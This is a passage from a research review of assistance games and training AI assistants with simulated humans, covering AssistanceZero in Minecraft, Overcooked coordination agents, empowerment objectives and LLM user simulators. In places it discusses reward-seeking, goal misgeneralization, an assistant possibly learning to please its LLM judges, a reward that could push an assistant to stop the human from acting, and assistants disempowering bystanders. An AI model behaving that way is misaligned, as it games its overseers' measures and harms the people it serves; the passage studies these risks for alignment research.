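That makes the starting point important, and Turner has revised his view of it. In 2025 he acknowledged that he had overlooked that language models already know about reward before reinforcement learning begins, so training could strengthen thoughts about it. He now considers reward-seeking more likely than he did in 2022, although he still predicts that ordinary training will not produce it spontaneously. The same reasoning applies to assistants. A language model has read many requests that turned out to be ambiguous, so it may already have a concept of not knowing what someone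 means, which training could strengthen. It has also read many people who sound confused, so that cue is available too.

Turner limited his original claim to methods such as proximal policy optimization, which adjust a policy without a model of the world. How far the claim extends is disputed. The writer known as Gwern argued that a broad range of algorithms do optimize reward, and *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a later question on an online forum, asks for proofs or experiments that would settle the matter. In a system like AssistanceZero, the designers programmed the search to compare actions by their predicted reward, so the doubt shifts to whether those predictions are right.

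### Premises that experiments could decide

Some premises in this dispute can be tested now, but others are about the future. Whether powerful AI will be partly programmable depends on what companies choose to build, and no current experiment can show how training will turn out in systems that design other AIs.

| Premise | Who relies on it | A test |
|---|---|---|
| Assistants that behave alike in training can differ in when they ask elsewhere | Shah | Train many copies from different starting weights and compare them in distinguishing situations |
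| Goals hold up if training is as varied as later use | Yudkowsky | Vary how often the cue and real ambiguity come apart in training |
| An assistant that learns to predict the goal also acts on its prediction | Supporters of hybrid systems | Alter the prediction and see whether the decision to ask changes |
| A greater variety of goals favours inference over habits | Hubinger and colleagues | Increase the number of goals while keeping the cue equally reliable |
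| Proxies come before the true goal | Hubinger and colleagues | Test copies of the network saved at intervals during training |
| Concepts learned earlier affect what the reward strengthens | Turner | Train a language model and an untrained network on the same game |

The premise that the agent acts on its predictions holds automatically if a search uses them to choose every action. It is less certain in AssistanceZero, where the network also learns to imitate the search. Laidlaw and colleagues found that their assistant did just as well with the search switched off, and in that setting nothing required its actions to agree with its predictions about the goal.

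## What have agents trained in assistance games learned so far?

*Learning to Interactively Learn and Assist* (Woodward, Finn and Hausman, 2019) tested what an assistance-game reward alone can teach. It trained pairs of networks, a principal and an assistant, to collect objects on a five-by-five grid. Only the principal, which played the human, could see which of two kinds of object to collect. Picking up an object of the right kind earned both networks 1 point, and picking up the wrong kind lost them both 1 point. The assistant was not trained to predict the goal and did not receive its score until the episode ended, so it had to infer the goal from the principal's movements.

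On 100 layouts outside the training set, the pairs averaged 4.6 points, compared with 4.0 for a principal trained to work alone and 4.9 for a pair whose assistant could see the goal. In a second version, the principal lost 0.4 points for every move. It then left most of the collecting to the assistant, which earned 3.2 of the pair's 3.6 points. A lone principal scored only 1.2 in this version. The assistant could learn something even from a principal that stayed still. Removing the assistant's memory lowered the pair's score in this version to 2.0.

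The assistant also learned behaviour that looks like deference. When each network could see only the neighbouring squares, the assistant stayed close to the principal until a move revealed the goal, then went off to collect objects alone. In a tiny L-shaped corridor with one object, the two networks learned to use movement as a question and an answer. The assistant could see the goal in only half of the episodes. In the other half, it moved into the principal's view, and the principal went to look at the object and took one further step towards it only if it was the right kind.

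The corridor experiment, however, cannot show whether the assistant deferred because it was uncertain or because it had learned to respond to a cue. The assistant's input either contained the goal or didn't, so the rule "approach the principal when the goal is missing" would have worked every time. There were also only eight possible tasks, and Woodward and colleagues tested the networks on the same eight used in training.

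Ten people tested a different set of assistants by collecting lemons or plums in 20 games with an assistant and 20 alone. They averaged 4.2 points with an assistant and 3.8 without. But in 12% of the assisted games, the assistant collected only the wrong fruit. Excluding those games raises the average to 4.7, about the same as the assistants achieved with their training partners. The rounded averages imply that people scored only about 0.5 in the excluded games, far less than they scored alone.

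The assistant's behavior in these games looks like goal misgeneralization, since it competently collected fruit that the reward penalized. Woodward and colleagues attribute this to co-adaptation, meaning the assistant had learned the habits of one partner. In the experiment with limited vision, for example, pairs tended to start every episode by moving in the same direction, and that direction differed between training runs.

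An assistant that had learned to infer its training partner's goal correctly could make the same mistake. Suppose each of the partner's steps goes towards the right fruit 95% of the time. After one step towards a lemon, the assistant should be 95% sure that the goal is lemons. If a person's first step is less deliberate, the assistant will often be wrong at first. But one step towards a plum would bring it back to even odds, and a second would make it 95% sure of plums. Checking whether the assistants ignored such contrary evidence in the bad games would reveal more about what they had learned than the error rate does.

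*The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019) found that a wrong model of the human can also do harm when the human is still learning. It simulated people who were learning which of several options was best, and an assistant that ignored this learning could be worse than no assistant. Assistants that used recurrent networks, which have memory, improved the results of all four kinds of imperfect learner.

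### Why ordinary reinforcement learning built nothing

These games had very few possible goals. A forum post, *human ai collaboration*, called assistance games "extremely intractable to solve" because deep reinforcement learning has trouble learning what someone wants while also coordinating with them. Its author's group chose to study coordination alone, using an agent that already knew the goal.

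Laidlaw and colleagues addressed both problems in Minecraft, where the number of possible houses is vast. Players have more than 20,000 possible actions, although most are invalid at any given moment. The goals are houses that people designed for an earlier project, and the researchers held some out for testing. In the first experiments, the human model was a network that imitated recorded players. Working alone, it completed 70.8% of a test house on average and placed or broke 200 blocks.

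| Assistant | House completed by the pair | Human model's actions | Share of house built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| PPO with memory | 71.6% | 203 | 0.0% |
| PPO without memory | 72.4% | 200 | 2.2% |
| The same, with reward only for its own actions | 74.0% | 200 | 3.5% |
| The same, with extra training to place correct blocks | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |
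| AssistanceZero with search switched off | 80.2% | 158 | 27.3% |

Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the standard training method mentioned earlier, easily learned to build a house that it could see, so building was not the problem. An action that is right with probability p earns 2p − 1 on average, which is positive only if p is above one half. An untrained assistant that is right 10% of the time loses 0.8 per action, while doing nothing earns zero. Laidlaw and colleagues think that PPO therefore learned to avoid building before it had learned anything useful about houses. The shared reward also depends on the human's actions, which makes it harder for the assistant to detect the effect of its own.

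The idle assistant would do nothing even if the human's goal were obvious, so the fact that it never overrides anybody does not show deference. It also earned little reward in training, so its idleness is not goal misgeneralization. The result is evidence about what PPO can learn in a large game, but provides little evidence about which goal a more successful network would pursue.

One of the aids changed the game itself by rewarding the assistant only for the blocks it placed. If a house needs 100 more blocks, the shared reward is the same whoever places them, but with this change, each block the human places leaves the assistant one fewer to earn reward from. Laidlaw and colleagues warn that this could be dangerous, because the assistant might try to stop the human from acting. That would be a flaw in the reward, not misgeneralization. There is no sign that it happened here, since the human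 model was as active as before.

Adding a goal-prediction loss to the best version of PPO reduced the assistant's share of the house from 7.2% to 2.8%, and no other version with this loss did better. One that also lacked the usual bonus for trying varied actions set the house back by 14.4%. The building results alone don't show whether the predictions were poor or the policy didn't use them.

### How AssistanceZero predicts and plans

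AssistanceZero separates inferring the goal from choosing actions. It extends AlphaZero, whose search relies on a game's written rules. The rules of an assistance game don't specify the human's actions or goal, so AssistanceZero trains a network to predict both. The network takes the history so far as input and has four outputs, called "heads".

| Head | Output | What training pushes it towards |
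|---|---|---|
| Policy | Probabilities for the assistant's next action | The probabilities that the search arrived at |
| Value | Expected future reward | The reward that actually followed |
| Goal | Probabilities of each block type at each location | The actual house |
| Human action | Probabilities for the human's next action | What the human model actually did |

The loss has one term for each head and a fifth that steadies the goal head:

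An agent in an assistance game can be trained with the loss L = λ₁ KL(π_search ‖ π) + λ₂ (V − G)² − λ₃ log p(θ | h) + λ₄ KL(p(θ | h) ‖ p_old(θ)) − λ₅ log p(aᴴ | h), where h is the interaction history, θ is the reward parameters, and aᴴ is the human's action. The first two terms train the policy π to match the search policy and the value estimate V to match the return G. The other three train the agent to predict θ and aᴴ from h, while keeping its prediction of θ close to its earlier one.

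KL measures how far one probability distribution is from another, h is the history, V is the predicted value, G is the discounted reward that followed, and the λs are weights. The fourth term keeps the goal head's predictions close to p_old, the predictions it made during the episode. Without this term, the head tended to overfit to the houses it had seen most recently. In a smaller comparison, removing the term reduced the assistant's share of the house from 25.2% to 18.1%, with a margin of about 5 points on each figure.

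The search then works as follows:

1. Starting from the current history, it picks an assistant action to try. It favours actions that have led to high values so far, that the policy head considers likely and that it has rarely tried.
2. It draws a human action from the predictions of the human-action head.
3. It works out the new state and estimates the reward by averaging over the possible goals: Σ R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ) p(θ | h).
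4. It repeats these steps until it reaches a history that it has not tried before. The value head estimates the reward still to come, and the search uses this to update the value of every action on the way there.
5. After many repetitions, the assistant chooses among its possible next actions, with a higher probability for those that the search tried more often.

This procedure can make waiting better than acting immediately. Suppose a location is empty, and the goal head gives a 60% chance that it should hold wood, 30% that it should stay empty and 10% that it should hold stone. Placing wood now is worth 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. If the human's next action will show what belongs there, the assistant can wait and then place the right block, if any, which is worth 0.7. The search can account for this because it adds each simulated human action to the history that the goal head uses to make predictions.

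Waiting matters less in Minecraft than this suggests, because the assistant can remove a wrong block. The rewards in an episode add up to the total progress towards the house, so removing a mistake earns back the point lost by making it. If the assistant places wood at once and repairs any mistake later, it also collects 0.7 on average, ignoring the effect of the delay. The game has no off switch and the assistant cannot ask questions in words, so it can defer only by waiting and accepting corrections, and it loses little reward if it doesn't wait.

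### Results with people

AssistanceZero built about a quarter of the house and reduced the human model's work by about a fifth. Laidlaw and colleagues then trained a new assistant with a more realistic human model. The new assistant built 26.0% of the house and reduced the human model's actions from 245 to 179.

For comparison, the researchers trained two assistants by imitation. The first learned to predict a human builder's next action without seeing the goal, and acted when it was confident of its prediction, much as a code-completion tool does. It built 2.3% of the house. The researchers made the second by training the first further on recordings of an expert human assistant, and it built 2.9%.

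Sixteen people then built a house with the new AssistanceZero assistant. Each person built the same house five times, first for practice and then in random order alone, with the second imitation-trained assistant, with AssistanceZero and with an expert human player. Nobody told the participants which assistant they were playing with. They rated helpfulness from 1 to 5:

| Assistant | Average rating |
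|---|---|
| Trained by imitation | 1.7 |
| AssistanceZero | 3.1 |
| Human expert | 4.0 |

People also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. The gap between the two trained assistants probably overstates the advantage of assistance games in general, because the imitation-trained one learned from only nine recorded sessions of expert assistance, though the researchers tried 540 combinations of settings for it.

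Participants were impressed by how AssistanceZero responded to corrections. If it built a wall too high and the person broke one or two of the extra blocks, it would break the rest, although nobody had programmed it to do this.

### Does the assistant act on a belief?

AssistanceZero has something like a belief, because its goal head outputs probabilities for θ. But this head learned from the actual houses, which the training program revealed afterward, so it isn't evidence that an assistance-game reward produces a belief by itself. When Laidlaw and colleagues trained an assistant on reward alone, it built almost nothing. Woodward and colleagues' networks did learn to track a goal from reward alone, but they had only two goals to distinguish.

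When the search is off, the policy head chooses actions without using the goal head's output, although the two heads share the network's earlier layers. The policy head had learned to copy a planner that used a belief. It may have done so by using the belief too, or by learning which actions the planner usually took when certain patterns appeared in the game.

A version of AssistanceZero without memory built almost nothing (−0.6%, with a margin of about 5 points). We would expect this if the network gathers evidence about the goal over time, but a habit such as "finish what the human has just started" may also depend on memory.

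A belief or a habit could also explain how the assistant responds to corrections. An assistant with a belief removes the other blocks because it takes the first correction as evidence for a lower wall. An assistant with a habit might remove any row of its own blocks once the human breaks one of them. The network's input shows who last changed each location, which is the information such a rule needs. A person could test the two explanations by breaking a single block in the middle of a wall to make a window. The assistant with a belief should usually leave the rest of the row alone, while the one with a habit would remove it.

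The test houses cannot settle the matter either. They were new to the assistant, but they came from the same collection as the training houses and presumably shared most of their regularities. If nearly all the houses have level walls, an assistant that always makes walls level would do well on both sets. A test would need to include someone who wanted a sloping wall and was clearly building one. Laidlaw and colleagues have released their code and models, so other researchers could run such tests.

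### Later work that builds the belief in

Several systems from 2026 have a built-in belief about the person's goal, rather than relying on training to produce one. *End-to-end Optimization of Belief and Policy Learning in Shared Autonomy Paradigms* (2026) describes a system that shares control with a person who is steering towards a goal the system doesn't know. A Bayesian module calculates the probability of each goal, and a network trained by reinforcement learning uses these probabilities to decide how much to assist. The network also receives other inputs, such as the distance to obstacles, so it could learn to step in near obstacles and make little use of the probabilities. Changing the probabilities while keeping the other inputs fixed would show whether it had.

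*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) extends assistance games to language models. Here, θ is a written description of what the user wants, and the reward is the value of the final result minus a penalty for the actions taken along the way, including questions. The assistant decides whether to ask a question by estimating how valuable the answer would be. This design makes uncertainty the reason the assistant defers, provided that the language model's estimates are sound.

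Ananthakrishnan and colleagues give the first efficient learning algorithms with a performance guarantee for repeated assistance games. Over many rounds, the human and the assistant approach at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the reward that the best pair of policies would have earned. Guaranteeing a larger fraction is computationally intractable. The assistant can use any "no-regret" algorithm, meaning one whose average reward approaches that of the best fixed policy in hindsight. Some of these algorithms just keep a running score for each possible response, so an assistant can meet the guarantee without representing what the human wants.

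Other researchers train language models to ask questions by rewarding them for the outcome. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) uses simulated users with hidden requirements, but fixes the number of questions in training, so the model learns what to ask but not when to ask. In *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026), a model learned to earn reward by asking a cooperative simulated user whether there was anything to add.

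### Helping without working out the goal

If a belief about the goal is so hard to learn, an assistant might do better to maximize the human's empowerment instead, meaning the influence of the human's actions on what happens next. Formally, empowerment is the mutual information between the human's action and a later state, or how much an observer learns about the state from knowing the action. Suppose a person chooses equally often between four directions. If every path is clear, the result reveals the choice completely, which is 2 bits of information. If crates block two of the directions, both of those choices leave the person in the same place, and the figure falls to 1.5 bits. An assistant can raise it again by moving the crates, without knowing where the person is going.

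An early method, *AvE* (2020), added an estimate of empowerment to the assistant's ordinary reward. In *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024), Myers, Ellis and colleagues found a way to estimate empowerment with neural networks in larger environments. They tested their assistant in the cooking game Overcooked with a simulated partner, but not with real people. In a cramped kitchen it scored 91.3, compared with 69.3 for an assistant that moved at random and 39.2 for one that tried to infer the partner's reward. In a ring-shaped kitchen, the scores were 8.4, 6.0 and 6.0.

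Myers and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, greater empowerment guarantees a higher minimum for people's average reward. One condition is that people's goals are spread evenly over all possible states, which real goals are not. They give the example of a couple who decide to have a child. The couple will have fewer choices of where to go on holiday, but an assistant should not try to prevent the child for that reason. An assistant rewarded for empowering people has no belief about θ to get wrong, but its reward is a proxy for what people want, so it can still do harm even if it learns that reward perfectly.

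An assistant can also leave people other than its user worse off. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, placed a bystander in small grid worlds with a user and an assistant that could move boxes. Depending on the conditions, the assistant reduced the bystander's empowerment in 27% to 96% of the worlds. How often it did so depended strongly on its objective, even when the layout stayed the same. The ordinary assistance game also leaves out bystanders' interests, because its reward contains only one person's goal.

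In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to code completion. Their assistant should write the predictable parts of a program and leave the decisions to the programmer. To build the training data, they cut off existing programs at random points and had a language model calculate how likely the following text was. They kept the longest continuation whose negative log probability was below a threshold η, and trained the assistant to write that much and then stop. With η = 0.32, the limit they used with simulated programmers, the whole continuation must have a probability of at least 80%. If the next three words have probabilities of 0.98, 0.95 and 0.5, the assistant should write two and stop, because the third would lower the combined probability to 47%.

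Eighteen people tried the assistant with a much looser threshold and compared it with an untrained model whose suggestions were at most 20 tokens (word fragments) long. Of them, 78% preferred the assistant. They accepted 8.1% of its suggestions and 6.2% of the untrained model's, and later deleted less of what they had accepted from the assistant. All the tasks were competitive programming problems, which are tidier than most real programming work.

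An assistant that stops where the programmer has a decision to make is deferring to the programmer, and here too the reason it stops matters. The language model calculated the probabilities before training began, and the assistant learned only where to stop. It may have learned to judge how predictable the next words are, or to stop where programs usually branch, such as at the start of a new function. Predictable text is also not always what the programmer wants. If most people make the same mistake at some point in a program, this training encourages the assistant to make it for them.

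## Do assistants trained with simulated people learn to help real ones?

The assistants in Minecraft and in the fruit-collecting games trained with simulated people because learning by trial and error takes more practice than real people can supply. In *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) trained each of their cooking agents for a billion steps. Their games with human players ran at five steps per second. At that speed, a person would have had to play for more than six years without a break to train one agent.

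An assistant trained on reward alone has to learn from the simulated person which actions indicate which goals. It can therefore learn to infer goals from any of that person's habits, even ones real people don't share.

When an assistant trained with simulated people does badly with real ones, it may have lost competence, learned a wrong goal, or misread the human. An assistant that misreads the human is trying to serve the right goal but draws the wrong conclusions from what the person does. An accurate human model would fix a misreading but not a wrong goal.

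### Agents that could cooperate only with themselves

In *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) studied this problem using a simplified version of the cooking game Overcooked. Two players put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, and serve it for a shared reward of 20. Both players know the goal, so an agent only has to work out how its partner will behave.

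Game-playing agents usually train by self-play, in which an agent practises with copies of itself. This works in chess and Go because an opponent's mistakes can only help the agent, but in a cooperative game a partner's mistakes hurt it. In one small example from the paper, the agent makes a move that would earn 8 if its partner responded well, but the partner responds badly and both get 1, the worst result in the game.

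The researchers recorded about 16 games between people in each of five kitchens and trained two imitation models on separate halves of the data. One model served as a training partner, and the other stood in for an unfamiliar person during testing. Agents trained through self-play scored very well with copies of themselves but far worse with the stand-in. An agent trained with the first human model did much better with the stand-in.

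Sixty people then played, each with one kind of agent. The agent trained with the human model did best in three kitchens and about as well as the best self-play method in the other two. Its overall advantage was statistically significant but smaller than in simulation, perhaps because people learned to work around the self-play agents. Carroll and colleagues excluded 41 games from this analysis, and in many of them people had ignored the task to see how the agent would react. With those games included, the advantage over plain self-play just missed significance (p = 0.06).

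In a kitchen with two pots, the self-play agents used only the top one, and would stand waiting for the human to serve soup from it while the human was filling the bottom one. In a ring-shaped kitchen, they moved as if everyone would walk in the same direction, and kept bumping into the human until the human gave way. The agent trained with the human model usually followed the human's choice of direction when it was carrying onions.

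The researchers also tested a planner, which calculates its moves from the rules of the game, in two of the kitchens. It was given the correct goal but still did badly with the stand-in human, largely because it planned for a partner that moves as efficiently as possible. Its score improved when the researchers gave it the stand-in's actual policy. An agent with the correct goal can therefore fail in this way because it mispredicts its partner. The self-play networks may also have learned habits, such as waiting by a particular pot, that an accurate human model would not have changed.

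### Does a partner need to be realistic, or just varied?

Carroll and colleagues also suggested that their human model may have helped only by exposing the agent to more situations, since it behaved more randomly than a self-play agent. They thought this unlikely, but Strouse and colleagues later found that training with varied partners could work better than training with a human model.

Their method, fictitious co-play, first trains 32 self-play agents from different random starting weights, so that the agents settle on different conventions. It saves three versions of each: an untrained one, a half-trained one and an expert. A new agent then practises with all 96. The researchers tested this agent with a human model and with other unfamiliar partners, and compared it with an agent that had practised only with the 32 experts.

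| Test partner | Meals delivered after training with all 96 | After training with experts only |
|---|---|---|
| Human model | 10.6 | 4.7 |
| New self-play agents of varied skill | 11.2 | 6.9 |
| Untrained agents | 8.6 | 1.0 |

The agent trained only with experts lost competence when its partner was useless. It delivered almost nothing, although in some of the kitchens one player can cook and deliver soup alone. More conventions also helped, up to a point. Deliveries with the human model rose from 8.4 with four self-play agents to 10.6 with 32, but only to 10.8 with 128.

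In games with 114 people, the agent trained with varied partners delivered significantly more meals than agents trained by self-play or with a human model, and people preferred it to both. It also used the two pots about as evenly as people did. The comparison may slightly understate how well training with a human model can work, since Strouse and colleagues built their human model from half of five recorded games per kitchen.

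*Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) took the idea further with CoMeDi, a method that searches for many different conventions. In a study with 25 people in the ring-shaped kitchen, its agent was the only one of four to beat the average score people achieved with an expert human partner.

Varied partners could help with cue-driven deference, as the example of the office assistant choosing between two Sams shows. In the earlier training mix, asking whenever the user hedged lowered average reward by only 0.008. Suppose instead that 30% of requests are ambiguous, and that half of the simulated users hedge exactly when their request is ambiguous, while the other half hedge in a random 30% of their requests. Then 10.5% of all requests are ambiguous but plainly worded, and another 10.5% are clear but hedged. An assistant that asks whenever the user hedges loses 0.8 on each request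 of the first kind and 0.2 on each of the second, an average loss of 0.105 across all requests. An assistant that checks the address book avoids this loss, so training would favour it much more strongly than in the earlier mix.

Training with simulated people prepares an assistant only for habits that the designers think to vary. In one version of Overcooked, soups can contain either onions or tomatoes. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a human who dislikes onions and fetches only tomatoes. An agent trained by fictitious co-play still added onions to the pot, which made a mixed soup worth nothing. The mixed soup was also worthless under the agent's training reward, so the agent most likely misread its partner.

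The project page, *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans*, attributes the problem to the training partners. They differed in skill and convention, but all were trying to maximize the same reward, so the agent never needed to work out what a partner liked. The page proposes giving the simulated partners hidden preferences of their own, which brings the training closer to an assistance game, where θ changes from one episode to the next.

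Overcooked is still used to test cooperation. *CooT* (2025) studies agents that learn to coordinate with a partner from the context of their play together. Each participant played with seven agents in each of three kitchens.

### Which human model makes the best building assistant?

Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight models of human players in Minecraft. Two were networks trained only to build the house efficiently. Three learned to imitate five people from 18 recorded sessions, half of which included a human assistant. The last three combined imitation with search, looking ahead for moves that would help to finish the house but favouring those a person was likely to make.

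The researchers scored each model's predictions of people's actions by the average negative logarithm of the probability it had given to what the person actually did, so lower scores are better. They also had each model build alone and compared its speed with that of real people.

| Human model | Error, people building alone | Error, people with an assistant | Built after 5 minutes | Built after 20 minutes |
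|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward only (PPO) | 12.23 | 12.24 | 96% | 100% |
| Reward only (AlphaZero) | 6.85 | 6.52 | 97% | 100% |
| Imitation, solo sessions | 2.11 | 2.15 | 13% | 58% |
| Imitation, assisted sessions | 2.13 | 2.06 | 18% | 71% |
| Imitation, all sessions | 1.89 | 1.99 | 17% | 71% |
| Imitation and search, solo sessions | 2.18 | 2.37 | 40% | 82% |
| Imitation and search, assisted sessions | 2.25 | 2.29 | 42% | 92% |
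| Imitation and search, all sessions | 1.98 | 2.20 | 44% | 91% |
| Real people | – | – | 42% | 95% |

An error of 1.89 means that the model typically gave about a 15% probability to the person's next action. A model that treated all of the roughly 20,000 actions as equally likely would have an error of about 10. The PPO model did worse than that because it gave too much probability to efficient building, and people didn't build efficiently.

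Laidlaw and colleagues then trained an assistant with each model and tested it with all the others. Most assistants saved their new partners some work. Overall, assistants trained with models that combined imitation and search did best, and those trained with the two efficient builders did worst. The researchers chose the last model in the table to train the assistant that 16 people later tried.

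The pure imitation model with the lowest error in predicting single actions did not produce the best assistant. Its small mistakes added up, and it built much more slowly than people do. Accuracy in predicting the next action is therefore an incomplete test of a training partner.

These tests do not show why the assistants trained with efficient builders did worse. A likely reason is that such builders hardly ever misplace a block, so an assistant can safely treat every block as proof of what the house should look like. With a person who makes mistakes, the same assistant would treat misplaced blocks as proof too. It would be misreading the human, even though its beliefs about its training partner could be accurate.

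### How simulated users differ from real ones

For chat assistants, the human model is usually another language model told to play a user. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 such simulators with 451 people on τ-bench, a benchmark in which an agent handles customers' flight bookings and shop orders. People and simulators played the customer in the same 165 tasks, with the same agent.

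| Behaviour | People | GPT-4o | UserLM-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages that express uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% | 3.0% |
| Messages that express certainty | 1.0% | – | 10.6% |
| Short messages | 29.0% | 1.0% | – |
| Polite messages | 15.3% | 49.0% | – |
| Messages that switch to another approach | 8.4% | 19.1% | – |
| Names, order numbers and similar details per message | 2.6 | – | 4.8 |

GPT-4o is a general-purpose model from OpenAI, while UserLM-8B is a small model that learned to write users' messages from real conversations. The researchers counted expressions of uncertainty by matching words against a list, so the figures are approximate. They also combined all their measures into a score out of 100. Groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other, and the best simulator scored 76.0. More capable models were not reliably more lifelike. For instance, GPT-5.1 scored 73.5, only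 slightly above GPT-4o's 71.2.

Most general-purpose simulators also made the agent's tasks easier. The agent completed 63.6% of them with people and up to 77.8% with simulators, which tended to give all the details at once and stay patient when something went wrong.

GPT-4o hedged even when its instructions were unambiguous, which could distort what an assistant learns about uncertainty. Suppose the office assistant cannot see the address book and 10% of requests are ambiguous. Real users hedge in half of the ambiguous requests and 2.6% of the clear ones, or about 7.3% overall. After a real user hedges, the request is about 68% likely to be ambiguous. A simulated user hedges in 14.6% of requests whether or not they are ambiguous, so after a hedge the probability is still 10%.

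With the same rewards as before, acting after the simulated user hedges is worth 0.9 and asking is worth 0.8, so the assistant learns to ignore hedging. With a real user, acting after a hedge is worth only about 0.32, so the assistant should ask. Its mistake is to apply a correct belief about the simulated user to a real one. A simulator that hedged only in ambiguous requests would cause the opposite problem, by making hedging look more informative than it is. The rates that Zhou and colleagues measured cannot show which problem to expect from a given simulator, because they don't measure how closely its hedging follows real ambiguity.

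Making a simulator more lifelike is hard. In a small trial on 50 tasks, the researchers gave another model, GPT-5-mini, a prompt based on their findings. Some of its behavior became more like people's, but its overall score fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

### Assistants that differ only in their simulated user

In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) measured how much the simulator matters for training. They trained several copies of a small language model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, varying only the simulated user.

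The set-up is close to an assistance game. Each conversation has an intent, such as rewriting a text concisely, which is given to the simulated user but not to the assistant. Each sends up to five messages. Two other language models, which are also given the intent, then score the whole conversation, and the assistant's reward is the average of their scores.

The researchers used four simulators, all based on the same larger model:

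1. A basic role-playing simulator followed a prompt to act as a user with the given intent.
2. A second role-playing simulator began each conversation with a real user's first message.
3. A third role-playing simulator also received a randomly chosen persona, such as an impatient user.
4. A fitted simulator learned to write users' messages from WildChat, a large collection of real conversations with OpenAI's chatbots.

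In the main test, 283 people wrote a blog post, a story or a personal statement with two assistants side by side. They did this for at least five turns, choosing the better response each time and continuing from there. The assistant trained with the basic role-playing simulator won 50.6% of its comparisons with the untrained one, indistinguishable from chance. The assistant trained with the fitted simulator won 58.1% against the untrained assistant and 57.3% against the one trained with the role-playing simulator.

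Testing each assistant with each simulator shows that training with the role-playing simulator greatly raised the assistant's reward. The table gives the judges' average scores out of 100. The last row is for a second fitted simulator, which was built from later conversations and was not used to train the assistants.

| Tested with | Untrained | Trained with basic role-play | Trained with role-play, real first message | Trained with role-play, personas | Trained with fitted simulator |
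|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic role-play | 68.5 | 88.5 | 87.6 | 87.6 | 88.7 |
| Role-play, real first message | 63.3 | 82.9 | 86.8 | 86.3 | 87.5 |
| Role-play, personas | 63.1 | 79.8 | 82.0 | 83.8 | 84.8 |
| Fitted simulator | 60.9 | 72.9 | 78.2 | 80.3 | 82.5 |
| Second fitted simulator | 61.1 | 73.0 | 74.7 | 76.8 | 82.8 |

A developer who tested only with the basic role-playing simulator would find almost no difference between the assistants in the second and last columns of scores, but testing with either fitted simulator shows a gap of nearly 10 points. In a related comparison, the gap between the assistant trained with the fitted simulator and one trained with role-play grew during the conversation.

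Even tests with the fitted simulators overestimated the role-play-trained assistant. It scored 12 points higher than the untrained assistant in those tests, but people did not prefer it. One possible explanation is that the assistant learned what the judges like, since the same two judges scored it in training and in this test. That part of the problem would come from a flawed reward rather than goal misgeneralization.

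Suh and colleagues also tested the assistants on 1,024 difficult tasks from real users, using different judges and a checklist of requirements for each task. The untrained assistant met 51.1% of the requirements, the three role-play-trained assistants met 53.6%, 56.6% and 57.7%, and the one trained with the fitted simulator met 61.5%. Real opening messages and personas therefore helped, but less than fitting the simulator to real users. Using a larger fitted simulator significantly improved the result, to 64.8%, while using a larger role-playing model brought no significant improvement.

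Lost competence probably doesn't explain the role-play-trained assistant's results. It did no worse with people than the untrained assistant did, and it matched the assistant trained with the fitted simulator on mathematics and programming tasks. The two trained assistants differed most in creative writing, role-playing and editing, where success depends more on the particular user. People who disliked the role-play-trained assistant's answers often called them stiff and full of bullet points.

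This evidence fits two explanations. The assistant may have been trying to give people what they wanted but expected them to explain it as fully as the simulator did. Or it may have learned to produce a thorough, tidy draft whatever the user wanted, because such drafts satisfied a cooperative simulated user. One way to find out would be to show the assistant the hidden intent. We could conclude that it had been misreading people if it then served them as well as the other assistant did, or that it had learned the wrong goal if it kept producing the same stiff drafts.

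The fitted simulator's success is surprising, given that Zhou and colleagues found that four models trained to simulate users or behave like people scored only 46.9 to 67.2 for realism. One of the four was UserLM-8B, whose recipe Suh and colleagues had followed. But the two studies used very different tasks. A model trained on ordinary chats may imitate chat users well and still be bad at playing a customer with detailed instructions, which is how Zhou and colleagues explain the agent's low success rates with these simulators.

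A fitted simulator can also become less realistic as the assistant trains. The one in this experiment had learned how people respond to OpenAI's models from 2023 and 2024. If the assistant began asking many more questions than those models did, the simulator would have few examples of people's answers to draw on.

### A simulated user that also gives the reward

*Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (Naous, Boutilier and colleagues, 2026) describes simulators trained to judge the assistant as well as talk to it. Before each new message, the simulator writes a private assessment of the assistant's last response, including a rating from 1 to 5. The training conversations came from WildChat, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro inferred the assessments used for training from what each user wrote next.

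One test measured whether the simulators criticized the assistant at the same points as real users had. On a scale where 100 is a perfect match, the smallest simulator scored 69, compared with 57 for a model of the same size with only a prompt. A fitted simulator without private assessments scored 72, and Gemini with only a prompt scored 79. Gemini's score may be inflated because Gemini had also labelled the real users' reactions and judged the simulators' replies. In a separate set of conversations that people had themselves rated, the smallest simulator's ratings correlated at 0.38 with the real ones, compared with 0.24 for the prompted model.

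They then trained a small assistant with different simulators and sources of reward, and tested it on the same benchmark of real users' tasks:

| Simulated user | Source of reward | Requirements met |
|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 28.8% |
| Prompted | Separate judge | 39.8% |
| Prompted | Its own ratings | 40.5% |
| Fitted | Separate judge | 40.6% |
| Fitted, with private assessments | Separate judge | 41.1% |
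| Fitted, with private assessments | Its own ratings | 41.4% |

Using the simulator's own ratings cut the computation needed for training by more than half. But training with any simulator produced most of the improvement, and the choice of simulator mattered much less than it did for Suh and colleagues. Every simulated conversation here began with a real user's first message, which may have narrowed the gap between simulators. Naous and colleagues did not test the trained assistants with live users, so we don't know whether people would notice the difference.

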